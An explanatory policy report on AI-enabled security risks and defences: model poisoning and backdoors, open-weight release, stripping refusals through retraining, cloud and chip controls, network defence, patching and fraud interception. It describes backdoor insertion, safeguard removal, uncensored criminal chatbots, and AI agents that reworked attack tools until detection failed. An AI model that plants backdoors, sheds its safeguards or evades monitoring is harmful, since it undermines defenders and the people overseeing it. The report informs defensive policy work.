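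| Tampering | Signed weights | Protected logs | Controlled build |
|---|---|---|---|
| An intruder replaces the finished model with an altered copy | Expose the change | May show who made it | Does not help, because training is over |
| An employee secretly adds training data | Do not help | May show who added it | Blocks or exposes the unapproved data |
| An outsider plants text on a public website that the developer collects | Do not help | Can help trace the text's origin once someone finds it | Does not help if the developer approved the data |

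Even approved data can be poisoned, so developers also need to filter it and track where it came from. In May 2025, American and foreign security agencies named maliciously modified data as a main risk, according to Alston & Bird's *NSA, CISA, FBI, and International Partners Issue Joint Guidance*.

Developers can also check the finished model for suspicious behaviour or its weights for suspicious patterns, then monitor the model in use in case they missed something. Banerjee and Aarne consider all these defences seriously underdeveloped and doubt that market pressure alone will fix this. A hidden backdoor may cost a developer nothing until someone discovers it, whereas the developer quickly loses money when its service goes down.

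### What NSPM-11 requires

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), which the White House published as *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026). Most of it concerns the government's own use of AI, but several parts deal with protecting models.

The memorandum gave the defence and energy secretaries, the Director of National Intelligence and the director of the NSA 120 days, until 3 October, to develop partnerships with companies to help secure the most advanced American AI, including against malicious distillation. Agencies may share threat intelligence, help vet employees, test companies' defences and improve the security of data centres. They may also support security research that companies cannot do alone. This could help developers defend against foreign intelligence services. However, companies can decline,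 and the memorandum sets no minimum security level.

Officials had the same 120 days to draw up basic security practices and standard testing methods for the government's own AI. National security agencies must also make sure, through contracts or other means, that no company or adversary can disable an AI system they depend on or substantially change it without the government's knowledge and approval.

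That rule addresses tampering by outsiders and unwelcome changes by the supplier. It could also delay useful repairs. A developer that discovered a backdoor in a model the military uses might need the government's approval before replacing the weights.

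## Can anyone detect misuse of models and computing power outside a developer's control?

When an offender runs an AI model on their own computer, the model's developer cannot detect it. Cloud companies, chip makers and governments can sometimes detect the computing power involved, but they learn more about who has it than about how it is used. The strongest controls on an open-weight model are those its developer applies before release.

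### What a developer gives up by releasing the weights

When someone runs a downloaded model, the developer has no account to ban, and the only log is one the user chooses to keep. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026), a master's project at Tsinghua University, points out that users can also copy, alter and redistribute the model without the developer's knowledge. If the developer later finds that the model is dangerous, it can publish a safer version but cannot recall the old one.

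Users can also remove the safeguards, as can anyone who steals a model's weights. Separate filters run on the user's machine, where the user can switch them off. Refusals are part of the model, but further training can remove them. Developers usually add refusals late in training, after the model has learned about the dangerous subject. This changes how the model responds but leaves much of the knowledge in place, and undoing it takes a tiny fraction of the computing used to build the model.

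### Criminal chatbots and resold access

Criminals can buy a chatbot without safeguards instead of making one. In 2023 the security company SlashNext described WormGPT, a chatbot sold on a hacking forum and reportedly based on GPT-J, an open-weight model from 2021. In 2025 another security company, Cato Networks, examined two newer chatbots sold under the same name. One used Mixtral, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral. The other sent customers' requests to Grok, which the American company xAI runs on its own service. xAI could cut off the Grok version by closing the seller's account, but Mistral had no such control over the Mixtral version. Sellers have a reason to exaggerate what these chatbots can do, and an advertisement does not show that any customer caused harm.

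Resold access to a closed model leaves more evidence because the requests still reach the developer. But proxy services mix requests from different users, which can hide who sent a particular one.

Nobody knows what share of offenders use downloaded models. AI companies' reports are a poor guide because they cover only people who use those companies' services. Anthropic learned of the local models behind Mali's surveillance platform only because people involved also used Claude. OpenAI likewise learned of the local models behind the campaign against Japan's prime minister only because people involved also used ChatGPT.

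### How far open models trail the best closed ones

According to Zhang, Epoch AI has estimated that open-weight models trail leading closed models by six months to a year, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* repeated the estimate. Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public in April 2026. If the same lag applied to hacking, an open-weight model would match its hacking ability between October 2026 and April 2027. The lag may be longer or shorter for hacking than for other abilities.

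Offenders can partly make up for a weaker model by using more computing power when they run it, for example by having it attempt a problem many times and combining the results. *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers at Google DeepMind and GovAI, gives two examples. In one, a technique brought an open-weight model with only 4 billion weights level with o3-mini, a larger OpenAI model. In the other, DeepSeek-V3.2 beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. Extra computing power helps only within limits, but it makes a lead in model quality less protective than it appears.

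### Testing before release

Developers can test an open-weight model for dangerous abilities before they release it. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss-120b, which it released in August 2025. One test measured the practical know-how and troubleshooting skills needed for dangerous biology. The model scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's leading closed model, and open-weight models from DeepSeek and Moonshot AI did about as well. The best models came within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. According to Zhang, OpenAI's report concluded that the release could add new biological risks, but the company released the model.

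The usual defence of such a decision is that its marginal risk is small, meaning the model adds little to what offenders can already do. Comparable open-weight models were available, but the same argument could justify a long series of releases, each only slightly more dangerous than the last.

Test results also depend on which attacker the testers assume. A beginner with a week will get less from a model than a well-funded laboratory with a year. Zhang therefore wants developers to specify in advance the attacker's technical skill, knowledge of the subject, organisation, equipment, money and time. This would make results easier to compare and reveal when a developer had tested only against amateurs.

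A test is also only valid for the tools that exist at the time. Goemans and colleagues note that others may later build software around a model and greatly increase its abilities. The developer of a closed model can then test it again and add safeguards, but the developer of an open-weight model would have to anticipate the new tools before release.

### Safeguards meant to survive retraining

A model that never learned something dangerous has less for an attacker to recover. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They removed texts related to biological threats from the training data, using a list of suspicious terms and then a classifier. They trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on the filtered data and some on the full set, and then tried to put the missing knowledge back.

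The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. Earlier safeguards, added after the main training, had withstood less than a tenth as much. The researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities, and the filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

However, the filtered models could still use dangerous information that someone supplied with a request, for example through a search tool. Filtering therefore protects best against users who cannot find the information themselves. The models were also small, and a state laboratory could do much more retraining.

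Filtering training data is probably less useful against hacking. A model learns to find software flaws largely by learning to program, and a developer cannot remove programming from that data without ruining the model for ordinary users. Anthropic's finding about distillation and hacking abilities, mentioned earlier, also suggests that filtering is less useful here.

Developers can also simulate attempts to retrain a model while they are training it, and adjust the weights so that those attempts fail. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa et al., 2024) reported that a safeguard built this way withstood hundreds of steps of retraining. Later that year, *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi et al., 2024) showed that small changes to the attack could defeat such protections. Developers who test a safeguard against only a few attacks can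 easily overestimate it, and they cannot repair it in the copies people already have.

### The dispute over open release

Open release lets independent researchers examine a model directly and find flaws that its developer missed. It also lets companies build products without depending on a few large developers, which limits those developers' control over prices and access. If a closed model's filters block a security tester's defensive work, the tester can use an open-weight model without anyone's approval. A hospital can run one without sending patients' records to another company.

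The main objection is that attackers get the same access and nobody can revoke it. An attacker needs only one flaw, while a defender has to protect every system. Mistakes by AI also tend to harm defenders more, because a bad repair can break a working system, while an attacker may lose little from a failed attack. Zhang cites early polling of experts that suggests AI may favour attackers, at least in the short term.

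The strength of each case depends on the model. The benefits easily justify releasing a model that adds little to what offenders already have. For a much more capable model, waiting is safer because a developer can release the weights later but can never take them back. Public bodies in Britain and the United States recognise restrictions on release as one of the strongest available safeguards, but Zhang finds no clear process for deciding when to impose them. Withholding a model also achieves little if a competitor releases a similar one.

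### Why running a model is harder to spot than training one

Offenders who lack their own chips can rent them from a cloud company, which may then notice the misuse. The company is much more likely to detect misuse that involves a large training run than misuse of a finished model.

Training a language model takes roughly 6*ND* operations, where *N* is the number of weights and *D* is the number of training tokens. Running it takes about 2*N* operations per token. The table applies these estimates to a hypothetical model with 100 billion weights and 15 trillion training tokens, on chips that each perform 400 trillion useful operations a second.

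| Task | Operations | Chips and time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Training the model | 9 × 10²⁴ | About 4,300 chips for 60 days |
| Running it for a billion tokens | 2 × 10²⁰ | One chip for about 6 days |

A billion tokens is roughly 750 million words. Chips are often less efficient at running models than at training them, but even at a tenth of the speed, one chip would finish this job in only two months.

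Training a large model is conspicuous partly because thousands of chips must constantly exchange data, usually at one site. An offender running a finished model can split the work among several cloud companies, each of which sees only a small job like those of its honest customers. Some misuse, such as searching many programs for vulnerabilities, needs more computing power, but Goemans and colleagues doubt that even this would reliably stand out.

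### What a cloud company can check

Goemans and colleagues discuss three kinds of check for cloud companies.

| Check | What it can show | How an offender may escape it |
|---|---|---|
| KYC | Who the customer is | By using a front company or somebody else's identity |
| Patterns of computing use | A sudden or unusually large job | By keeping the job small or dividing it |
| Inspection of content | What the customer asks a model to do | By running the model on rented machines whose contents the cloud company cannot read |

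Content inspection is most practical when the cloud company runs the model for its customers. Automated systems can then check requests for a few serious kinds of misuse, such as work on dangerous pathogens, and keep only the records that trigger a warning. Inspection is harder when customers rent bare machines, because they can install any model and encrypt their traffic. Confidential computing makes it harder still, because the technology that hides a developer's weights from a data centre's administrators can also hide an offender's work.

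The checks are more useful together. If a classifier detects possible hacking just as a customer's computing use rises sharply, the cloud company has a better reason to look at specific records. KYC information can also clear an innocent customer, such as a security firm that has already said it scans software for flaws.

Cloud monitoring raises a broader privacy problem than monitoring by an AI developer. Cloud companies store bank records, medical files and private messages, many of them belonging to people who have never dealt with the company. Inspecting all of this to find a few offenders would expose the data of many innocent people. Critics oppose even know-your-customer (KYC) checks, which they consider incompatible with privacy rules. Goemans and colleagues think content inspection on the necessary scale may be neither legal nor commercially practical. They support it only in a narrow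 form that protects privacy, and acknowledge that nobody has studied its feasibility in depth.

### The law on cloud customers

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed a know-your-customer (KYC) rule for cloud companies. American providers and their foreign resellers would have to verify the identity of foreign customers. BIS noted that companies in some other industries already do this. Fenwick's *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements* lists further duties, including conducting audits, warning the government about suspicious customers and reporting foreign customers who might train large models for hacking.

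This rule does not appear to have taken effect. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI policies, listed it as not enacted, based on a copy from March 2025. Goemans and colleagues still described cloud KYC as a proposal in June 2026. The rule rested on two executive orders, according to Akin Gump's *Commerce Issues Proposed Rule on “Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities” and Artificial Intelligence*. President Trump revoked one, the Biden administration's order on AI, in January 2025. The other, a 2021 order on malicious hacking, covers cloud companies more generally.

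The government has since introduced some KYC through its controls on chips. A January 2026 rule in the Federal Register (2026) allows certain chip exports to China case by case if, among other conditions, the recipient carries out rigorous KYC to prevent unauthorised remote use. A bill from June, the Cloud Security Act, would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026). This would help companies that already want to report misuse but would not put pressure on others to do so.

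A stricter rule took effect on 19 November 2026, which BIS (2026) said was meant to stop people from getting around the chip restrictions by renting computing power in other countries. Exporters need a licence if they know that advanced chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). The rule also covers companies whose ultimate parent is based in one of these countries, so data centres have to find out who owns their customers. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence.

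Under the rule, computing power counts as significant above 12 million units of "total processing performance", an official measure of chip capacity. Nvidia's H100 chip has about 15,800 units, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H100s. The rule could affect a Chinese company that trains large models, but it would not cover someone who rents a few chips to run a downloaded model for fraud. It also applies to customers because of where they or their parent companies are based, which is weak evidence of whether they intend harm.

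Data centres in the United States are exempt. *U.S. lawmakers crack down on smuggled chips* (Rogelberg, 2026) cites an estimate by the Center for Technology and Statecraft that they provide about 13% of China's remote access to American AI chips. ByteDance probably accounts for most of that access. It may be renting the equivalent of 60,000 of Nvidia's top Blackwell chips by the end of 2026, though the estimate ranges from 10,000 to 200,000. Closing this route could make detection harder, because the US government can gather intelligence more easily at home. The Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, suspects that Chinese companies prefer to rent elsewhere for that reason.

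### Checking where chips are

Export controls can help detect misuse because a licence records who is supposed to have the chips and where. If the chips turn up elsewhere, investigators have a lead. Rogelberg reports that Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, is suspected of diverting at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reports that US prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro in March 2026 with diverting chips to Chinese buyers.

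One way to locate a chip is to measure how quickly it answers a message. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs the number with a secret key and returns it. If the reply takes *t* milliseconds, the distance *d* between chip and server can be no more than

*d* = 200 km × *t* / 2

because signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond and have to go both ways. Suppose a company claims that its chips are in Kuala Lumpur, about 300 km from a server in Singapore. A reply within 6 milliseconds proves that the chip is no more than 600 km away. A reply from Shanghai, 3,800 km away, would take at least 38 milliseconds. A smuggler can delay a reply but cannot make it arrive faster than the signal can travel, so faking a nearby location would require extracting the chip's key. A slow reply is less conclusive because network congestion could also cause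 it.

CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from a research centre at Georgetown University, compared this method with alternatives such as video inspections and inventory software. It favours timed messages, with physical inspections to follow up suspicious results. It concludes that this system would be affordable, though not cheap, and would produce useful leads, but warns that location checks have serious shortcomings that have received too little attention.

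Location checks cannot show who is using a chip or for what. A chip can stay where its licence requires while a customer in another country uses it remotely. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators in December that there is "largely no difference" between remote use and possession. The Center for AI Safety, which campaigns for location checks, presents them as a way to protect privacy without government surveillance. Because the checks do not read customers' data, they are less intrusive than methods that do, but they also provide no direct evidence of hacking or fraud.

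The Chip Security Act would require some form of location check on exported AI chips. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman co-sponsoring the bill, said Nvidia representatives had privately told him the company could meet the requirements, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster had nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

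The bill had not become law by early December 2026. AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026) reported, citing Bloomberg, that the House's annual defence bill included it and that Congress was on track to pass the new export controls within days. Under the version that a House committee approved in March, the Commerce Department would have up to a year to impose the requirement and could choose periodic inspections instead of timed messages. Rehman argues in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) that inspections should come at random or at very short notice, because a company that knows the date can move incriminating equipment beforehand.

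## How are AI-powered cyberattacks detected and stopped at the target?

An organisation can protect its own network whichever AI model an attacker uses. These defences matter most when attackers use downloaded models, which no developer can monitor or switch off. Most of these defences predate AI-assisted hacking, but AI has shortened the time defenders have to act and made attackers harder to recognise by the tools they use.

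### The basic measures

An intruder needs a way in, then access to more of the network, then time to steal or damage something. Basic security makes each of these harder to get.

Attackers often get in through a vulnerability that the software's maker has already fixed. The maker publishes the fix, known as a patch, but each organisation has to install it. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) finds that even state-linked hackers often exploit flaws in internet-facing software whose owners were slow to install an available patch, according to Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*. Organisations can also disconnect systems that don't need to be on the internet. If a system is too old to patch or monitor, the NCSC advises replacing or disconnecting it, and assuming until then that someone may already have broken in (KBY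 Technologies, *NCSC Says AI Has Taken a Step Change in Offensive Cyber Capability*, 2026).

Attackers also get in with stolen passwords. Multi-factor authentication requires a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone, but a fraudulent login page can capture that too. The NCSC therefore prefers passkeys, because such a page cannot capture anything reusable from them. Passkeys may not help if an attacker tricks an employee into granting access through a genuine login page. The suspected Russian espionage group mainly used this method to get into cloud email accounts.

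Separating networks limits what an intruder can reach. A hospital might keep its scanners, staff email and visitors' Wi-Fi on different networks with few connections between them, so that someone who takes over a receptionist's computer cannot go straight to the scanners. Logs record who signed in, which programs ran and where data went. Without them, the hospital might never learn what an intruder took.

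Backups let an organisation recover after an attacker encrypts or deletes its files, provided the attacker can't reach the backups too. Staff need to rehearse the recovery, because an untested backup may be incomplete. Backups give little protection against a group like ShinyHunters, which steals data and threatens to publish it.

### Signatures and unusual behaviour

Some intruders will get in anyway, and defenders have two main ways to notice them. The first, signature detection, compares files and network traffic with traces of known attacks. A signature can be the hash of a malicious file, a distinctive fragment of its code or an internet address that attackers have used. When a security company discovers a new attack tool, it writes a signature for it and sends that signature to all its customers.

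A signature match is strong evidence of an attack, causes few false alarms, and can link the attack to a known group. But signatures cannot protect a new tool's first victims, and a file's hash stops matching if the attacker changes a single character.

Behavioural detection looks for unusual activity instead. The software learns what is normal for each computer and user, then flags departures, such as an accountant's computer copying thousands of engineering files at 3 a.m. This can reveal an attack tool that nobody has seen before.

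One oddity usually has an innocent explanation, so these systems combine several. The security company Darktrace, in *From Click to Command* (2026), describes intrusions on Apple computers that defenders could recognise from a combination of weak signs, including regular messages to an outside server and connections to rarely used addresses. Darktrace sells behavioural detection, so it has an interest in such examples, but the principle is sound. If the signs are independent, then

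odds of a break-in = starting odds × *L*₁ × *L*₂ × *L*₃ …

where each *L* is how many times more common a sign is on compromised computers than on healthy ones. Suppose the starting odds are 1 to 100,000 (all figures here are invented). A connection to an unfamiliar server multiplies them by 20, a large upload by 50 and an unusual hour by 5. The odds are now 1 to 20, or a chance of just under 5%. If the computer has also stopped receiving security updates, which multiplies the odds by 40, the chance rises to 67%.

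However, signs are often related. An overnight backup would explain both the large upload and the unusual hour, so multiplying the two would exaggerate the danger. Behavioural systems can also miss a patient intruder who uses an employee's password and copies only a few files a day. If the intruder was already present when the software learned what was normal, the software may treat the intrusion as normal too.

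### Why signatures are losing value

In the past, detection signatures slowed spies down as well as stopping particular attacks, because replacing recognised tools took weeks of skilled work. Anthropic's September 2026 report describes how a suspected Russian espionage group, which Anthropic calls GTG-20006, largely avoided this work.

The group had custom tools for Windows computers and phones. Whenever a security product recognised one, AI agents altered and retested it until no product detected it, then placed the new version on disposable servers, ready for use. Human operators intervened mostly to refine the agents' instructions. Some of the software also blocked security updates on victims' computers, so those computers would not have received a new signature.

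Anthropic concludes that capable attackers can now, "at least in theory", get past such detections faster than defenders can produce them. The qualification matters because a tool that passed the group's own tests may still have been noticed on a victim's network. Anthropic links the operation to a group that public reports call Midnight Blizzard.

Rebuilding a tool changes its code but not what the attacker wants it to do. The table lists actions the Russian group took and signs that might have revealed them even if every file was new.

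| What the group did | What defenders could look for |
|---|---|
| Blocked security updates | One computer stops updating while the others continue |
| Registered its own devices with victims' cloud accounts | An account gains a device that its owner doesn't recognise |
| Exported entire mailboxes | Far more email leaves an account than usual |
| Altered the settings of hotel Wi-Fi systems | Guests' traffic goes to servers the hotel has never used |

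The group exported email from at least eight organisations and, in a separate break-in, stole more than 300,000 identity records from a North African government agency. Thefts on that scale are hard to disguise as ordinary work, but defenders still need to monitor the right logs to detect them.

Threat analysts say that hackers increasingly write new software for each target (Johnson, 2026, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*). This makes signatures less effective and also weakens attribution, since investigators have long identified groups partly by their tools. Signatures are still worth having because they are inexpensive and catch attackers who reuse old software.

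For now, many AI-run attacks are easy to notice because the programs that criminals use to direct AI agents try every possible weakness in quick succession, which leaves a lot of evidence in the target's logs. The NCSC warns that this may change if future versions are designed for stealth.

### Responding before the attacker finishes

Detecting an intruder helps only if someone acts in time. Johnson reports that Eric Loui, an analyst at the security company CrowdStrike, described an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina in which the attacker chose the target and gave an AI agent very basic instructions. Within 90 minutes, the agent had found and exploited a flaw. In one of the suspected ShinyHunters cases, the attacker stole data in bulk within hours of first gaining access. If a warning appears at 11 p.m. and an analyst reads it at 8 a.m., it may be too late to stop such a theft.

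Automatic responses could close that gap, but they are harder to build than automatic attacks. David Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, attributes this to a difference in feedback in *One does not simply defend agentically* (2026). An attacker's agent can tell whether its exploit worked, but a defender's agent may never learn whether an action prevented anything. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that defenders also have more to lose from a mistake.

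Chismon suggests judging each automated action by its reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. By these tests, software could reasonably disconnect a single suspicious laptop on its own, because a mistake would inconvenience one person and be easy to undo. Disconnecting a hospital's patient records on the same evidence could be more dangerous than the attack, so a person should approve it first, which means having staff available at night.

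The British government has nevertheless allocated £60 million to the first phase of Cyber Shield, a planned national network of AI agents that detect and block attacks. The NCSC expects defenders to keep a structural advantage because they run the networks and can monitor and change them. Chismon thinks attackers will benefit more in the short term. Both views can be true, because defenders benefit from controlling their networks only once they use that control.

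### The warnings and the rise in attacks

On 22 June 2026 the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) jointly warned about frontier AI, saying that "cyber risk assumptions can become outdated in months, not years" (Computer Weekly's *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes* (2026)). On 27 August the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft were among more than 100 signatories of an open letter saying there was a "limited window" to strengthen defences (CBS News' *OpenAI, Anthropic, tech leaders warn of "limited window"* (2026)). Several of these companies sell security products as well as AI, so they benefit if customers take the warning seriously.

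By late September software makers had issued record numbers of patches, but observers had not seen a comparable rise in attacks. On 24 November the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks assisted by AI (Kris B, Ellen T and Chismon, 2026, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*). The attackers combined software designed for red teams with cheap open-weight models or illegally resold access to closed ones. The most prominent program was Artex, which was reportedly used in an attack on the European Commission in October (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

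Press coverage of the finding gives no number of attacks, so the size of the rise is unclear. Earlier in November, the NCSC's annual review had found that exploitation had not grown in line with the number of vulnerabilities discovered. Both findings can be true, because AI-assisted attacks can become much more common while still growing more slowly than the number of newly found vulnerabilities.

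The NCSC also found that none of the exploited weaknesses were new and that good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it saw. AI makes old weaknesses more dangerous because an agent can check every system for them. Suppose a company has 200 systems on the internet, each with a 1% chance of a neglected flaw (these figures are also invented). A person who tries ten at random has about a 10% chance of finding a way in, while an agent that tries all 200 has an 87% chance. If the company cuts the number of systems it has on the internet to 20, the agent's chance falls to 18%.

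Preventable attacks can still be hard to prevent. A small council with old equipment and two technicians may know what it should do but be unable to do it. The finding also covers only attacks that the NCSC learned about, and victims may be least likely to notice attacks that used unknown flaws.

Some experts consider the public alarm excessive. In *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (Johnson, 2026), Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade of the security company SentinelOne said that people were using cybersecurity as an excuse for arguments about AI doom. Ciaran Martin, a former head of the NCSC, criticised Anthropic's chief executive for warning that a swarm of AI agents might take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. Martin said the warning was not credible because it lacked any explanation of how the takeover would work, how the swarm would persist or how it would escape law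 enforcement.

These critics mostly dispute claims that AI systems will escape human control. They accept that AI creates real security risks and, like the NCSC, believe that established controls can manage most of them.

A test published a week after the NCSC's finding makes it less certain that good practice will be enough in future. The AI Security Institute built a simulated company network called Zero Energy, which followed many recommended practices and had no deliberately planted flaws. KBY Technologies reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, with its cybersecurity safeguards switched off, broke through the network in all 12 attempts, at a median cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 attempts that it finished, while an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded.

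The simulated network had no security staff to notice the intrusion or respond. It was also smaller than most company networks, and a configuration mistake gave the models more initial access than the institute had intended. The NCSC says the results do not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation, but they do suggest that relying on keeping attackers out, without watching for those who get in, is increasingly risky. The NCSC expects open-weight models to have similar abilities during 2027.

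### The race to patch

Someone has to find a software flaw, check that it is real and decide how urgent it is. The software's maker then writes and tests a patch. Each organisation that uses the software remains exposed until it installs the patch. AI has sped up finding flaws far more than installing patches.

Microsoft fixed more than 1,200 vulnerabilities in November 2026, nearly 20 times the previous year's figure, according to The Straits Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026). The same month, the software company Atlassian fixed 318 and Google fixed 204 in its Chrome browser (CESNET's *Overview of interesting vulnerabilities*). A British pilot project called DROMOS used AI to look for weaknesses in government networks and found hundreds of potential problems.

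An AI model may report a flaw that nobody could exploit, or several researchers may report the same flaw. Someone has to reproduce the problem before a software maker spends time on it. The British government ran weekly sessions in which its teams used AI to scan public code. *When AI leaves the lab*, its account of those sessions, cautions that a model with a high test score may not be able to find and fix real vulnerabilities.

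Organisations need to rank patches because few can install hundreds at once. Technical severity is a poor guide on its own. A severe flaw on an isolated test machine might have a 1% chance of causing $2 million of damage, an expected loss of $20,000. A milder flaw in a public login page that criminals are already attacking might have a 40% chance of causing $200,000 of damage, an expected loss of $80,000, so it should be patched first. In August the acting director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), Nick Andersen, called for "ruthless prioritization".

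Publishing a patch starts a race, because attackers can study what changed and work out where the flaw was. If an organisation installs the patch after *T* days and attackers need *A* days to exploit the flaw, then

days at risk = *T* − *A*

or zero if the organisation is faster. Suppose the organisation takes 14 days. If attackers need 10, it is at risk for 4 days. If AI cuts their time to one day, it is at risk for 13. The danger has more than tripled although the organisation is no slower than before. When attackers discover the flaw before the software's maker does, the risk begins even earlier.

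The NCSC now wants organisations to patch internet-facing systems within hours. But a rushed patch may be faulty and disable the system it was meant to protect. Between 12 and 17 November 2026, Microsoft's email service failed, the US aviation authority grounded all flights and the National Security Agency's classified network went offline. Banks and airlines also had problems. Parekh (2026) notes in *AI*, a personal newsletter, that all the affected organisations denied that hackers were the cause, and that most of the failures followed an upgrade or repair. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* that banks and the NSA linked outages to patches for flaws that AI had found.

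An organisation can reduce both risks by installing a patch on a few machines first and making sure it can reverse the change. It can also put a vulnerable system behind a company login until the patch is ready. Only systems on the open internet need patching within hours, which is another reason to have fewer of them.

### Gold Eagle

If many companies use AI to search the same software for flaws, they will often find the same ones, and the software's maker may receive more reports than it can read. On 14 July 2026, following an executive order in June, the US government launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse to sort such reports and coordinate repairs. The Treasury, CISA and the Department of War manage it, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026).

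Gold Eagle works within VINCE, a platform at Carnegie Mellon University that CISA uses to tell software makers about flaws. Gold Eagle checks reports of flaws found with AI and removes duplicates. It then ranks the flaws and passes the information to software makers, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure such as power and water systems. Researchers who find flaws without AI still report them through VINCE. Participation is voluntary, and Gold Eagle coordinates repairs but does not order companies to make them (SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026)).

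Small organisations could benefit most from information sharing. In *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense*, published by GovCIO Media & Research, Bob Costello, a former chief information officer of CISA, said it would help local governments that cannot find and assess new flaws themselves. Its value to them depends on whether large companies contribute.

Companies have reasons to hesitate before reporting an unrepaired flaw. The report would be very useful to an attacker, and at the launch the government had not explained how it would protect such reports. A company might also worry that regulators or customers would use its report against it. Shane Barney, a former government security chief who now works at the security company Keeper Security, wants clearer legal protection for those who report voluntarily. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 offers some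 protection. But in early September, Wiley Rein warned that the act would expire at the end of that month unless Congress renewed it, and that it might not cover everything participants do through Gold Eagle.

Experts interviewed for *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) called the government's promises overblown, but thought Gold Eagle could help organisations decide what to patch first. There is little public evidence so far on whether it has sped up repairs. Even if it works as planned, it mainly helps with checking and ranking. The November outages suggest that installing patches safely is at least as difficult, and each organisation's own staff still have to do that work.

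## What stops AI-assisted fraud, propaganda and biological weapons work outside the model?

A fraudster still needs the victim to send money, however convincing the AI-written message is. A propagandist needs people to see the posts, and someone planning a biological attack needs biological material. Banks, phone companies, social media platforms and DNA suppliers can therefore intervene even when the offender used a model that no developer monitors.

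### How a scam reaches the money

OpenAI's February 2026 report divides scams into a "ping" (first contact), a "zing" (stirring up emotion) and a "sting" (taking the money). The Cambodian romance scam mentioned earlier began with social media adverts aimed at Indonesian men interested in golf, yachts and fine dining. The adverts led to an AI chatbot that posed as a flirtatious receptionist and sent the men to Telegram. There the scammers used ChatGPT to press them into paying for a series of increasingly expensive "tasks" by bank transfer or digital wallet.

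The advertising platform, Telegram and the banks each had a chance to stop the fraud. OpenAI thinks the targeted adverts did much to attract victims, so removing them might have prevented more harm than making the messages less fluent.

Payments to the fake law firms in the same report were harder to stop because the scammers asked for cryptocurrency, which nobody can recall once sent. They demanded a 15% "service fee" before releasing money they claimed to have recovered, or a deposit to activate an account. A bank's best chance to intervene is when the victim transfers ordinary money to buy the cryptocurrency. But the scammers sent bogus confidentiality agreements to discourage victims from seeking help, so some victims may have ignored a bank's warning.

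### Delaying payments and calling back

Banks look for signs such as a new recipient, an unusually large amount, or a receiving account that collects money from many strangers and empties at once. They can hold a suspicious payment while someone contacts the customer. A hold is worthwhile if

*p* × *s* × *L* > *c*

where *p* is the chance that the payment is fraudulent, *s* the chance that a delay would stop the fraud, *L* the amount and *c* the cost of the delay. Suppose *p* is 2%, *s* is 50% and *c* is $20 (invented figures). Holding a $12,000 payment saves $120 on average, so the bank should hold it.

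In one letter, the romance scammers demanded 20.5 million rupiah, or about $1,200 (OpenAI's report gives $12,000, apparently by mistake). With the same figures, holding that payment would save only $12, so the bank would let it through. A series of rising payments also makes the recipient look familiar to the bank by the time the scammers ask for a large sum.

Since October 2024, British rules have let banks delay a payment by up to 72 hours if they reasonably suspect fraud. Banks must also refund most victims of domestic transfer fraud, up to £85,000, and the sending and receiving banks split the cost. This gives the receiving bank a reason to look for fraudsters among its own customers. The refund rule does not cover cryptocurrency or payments abroad.

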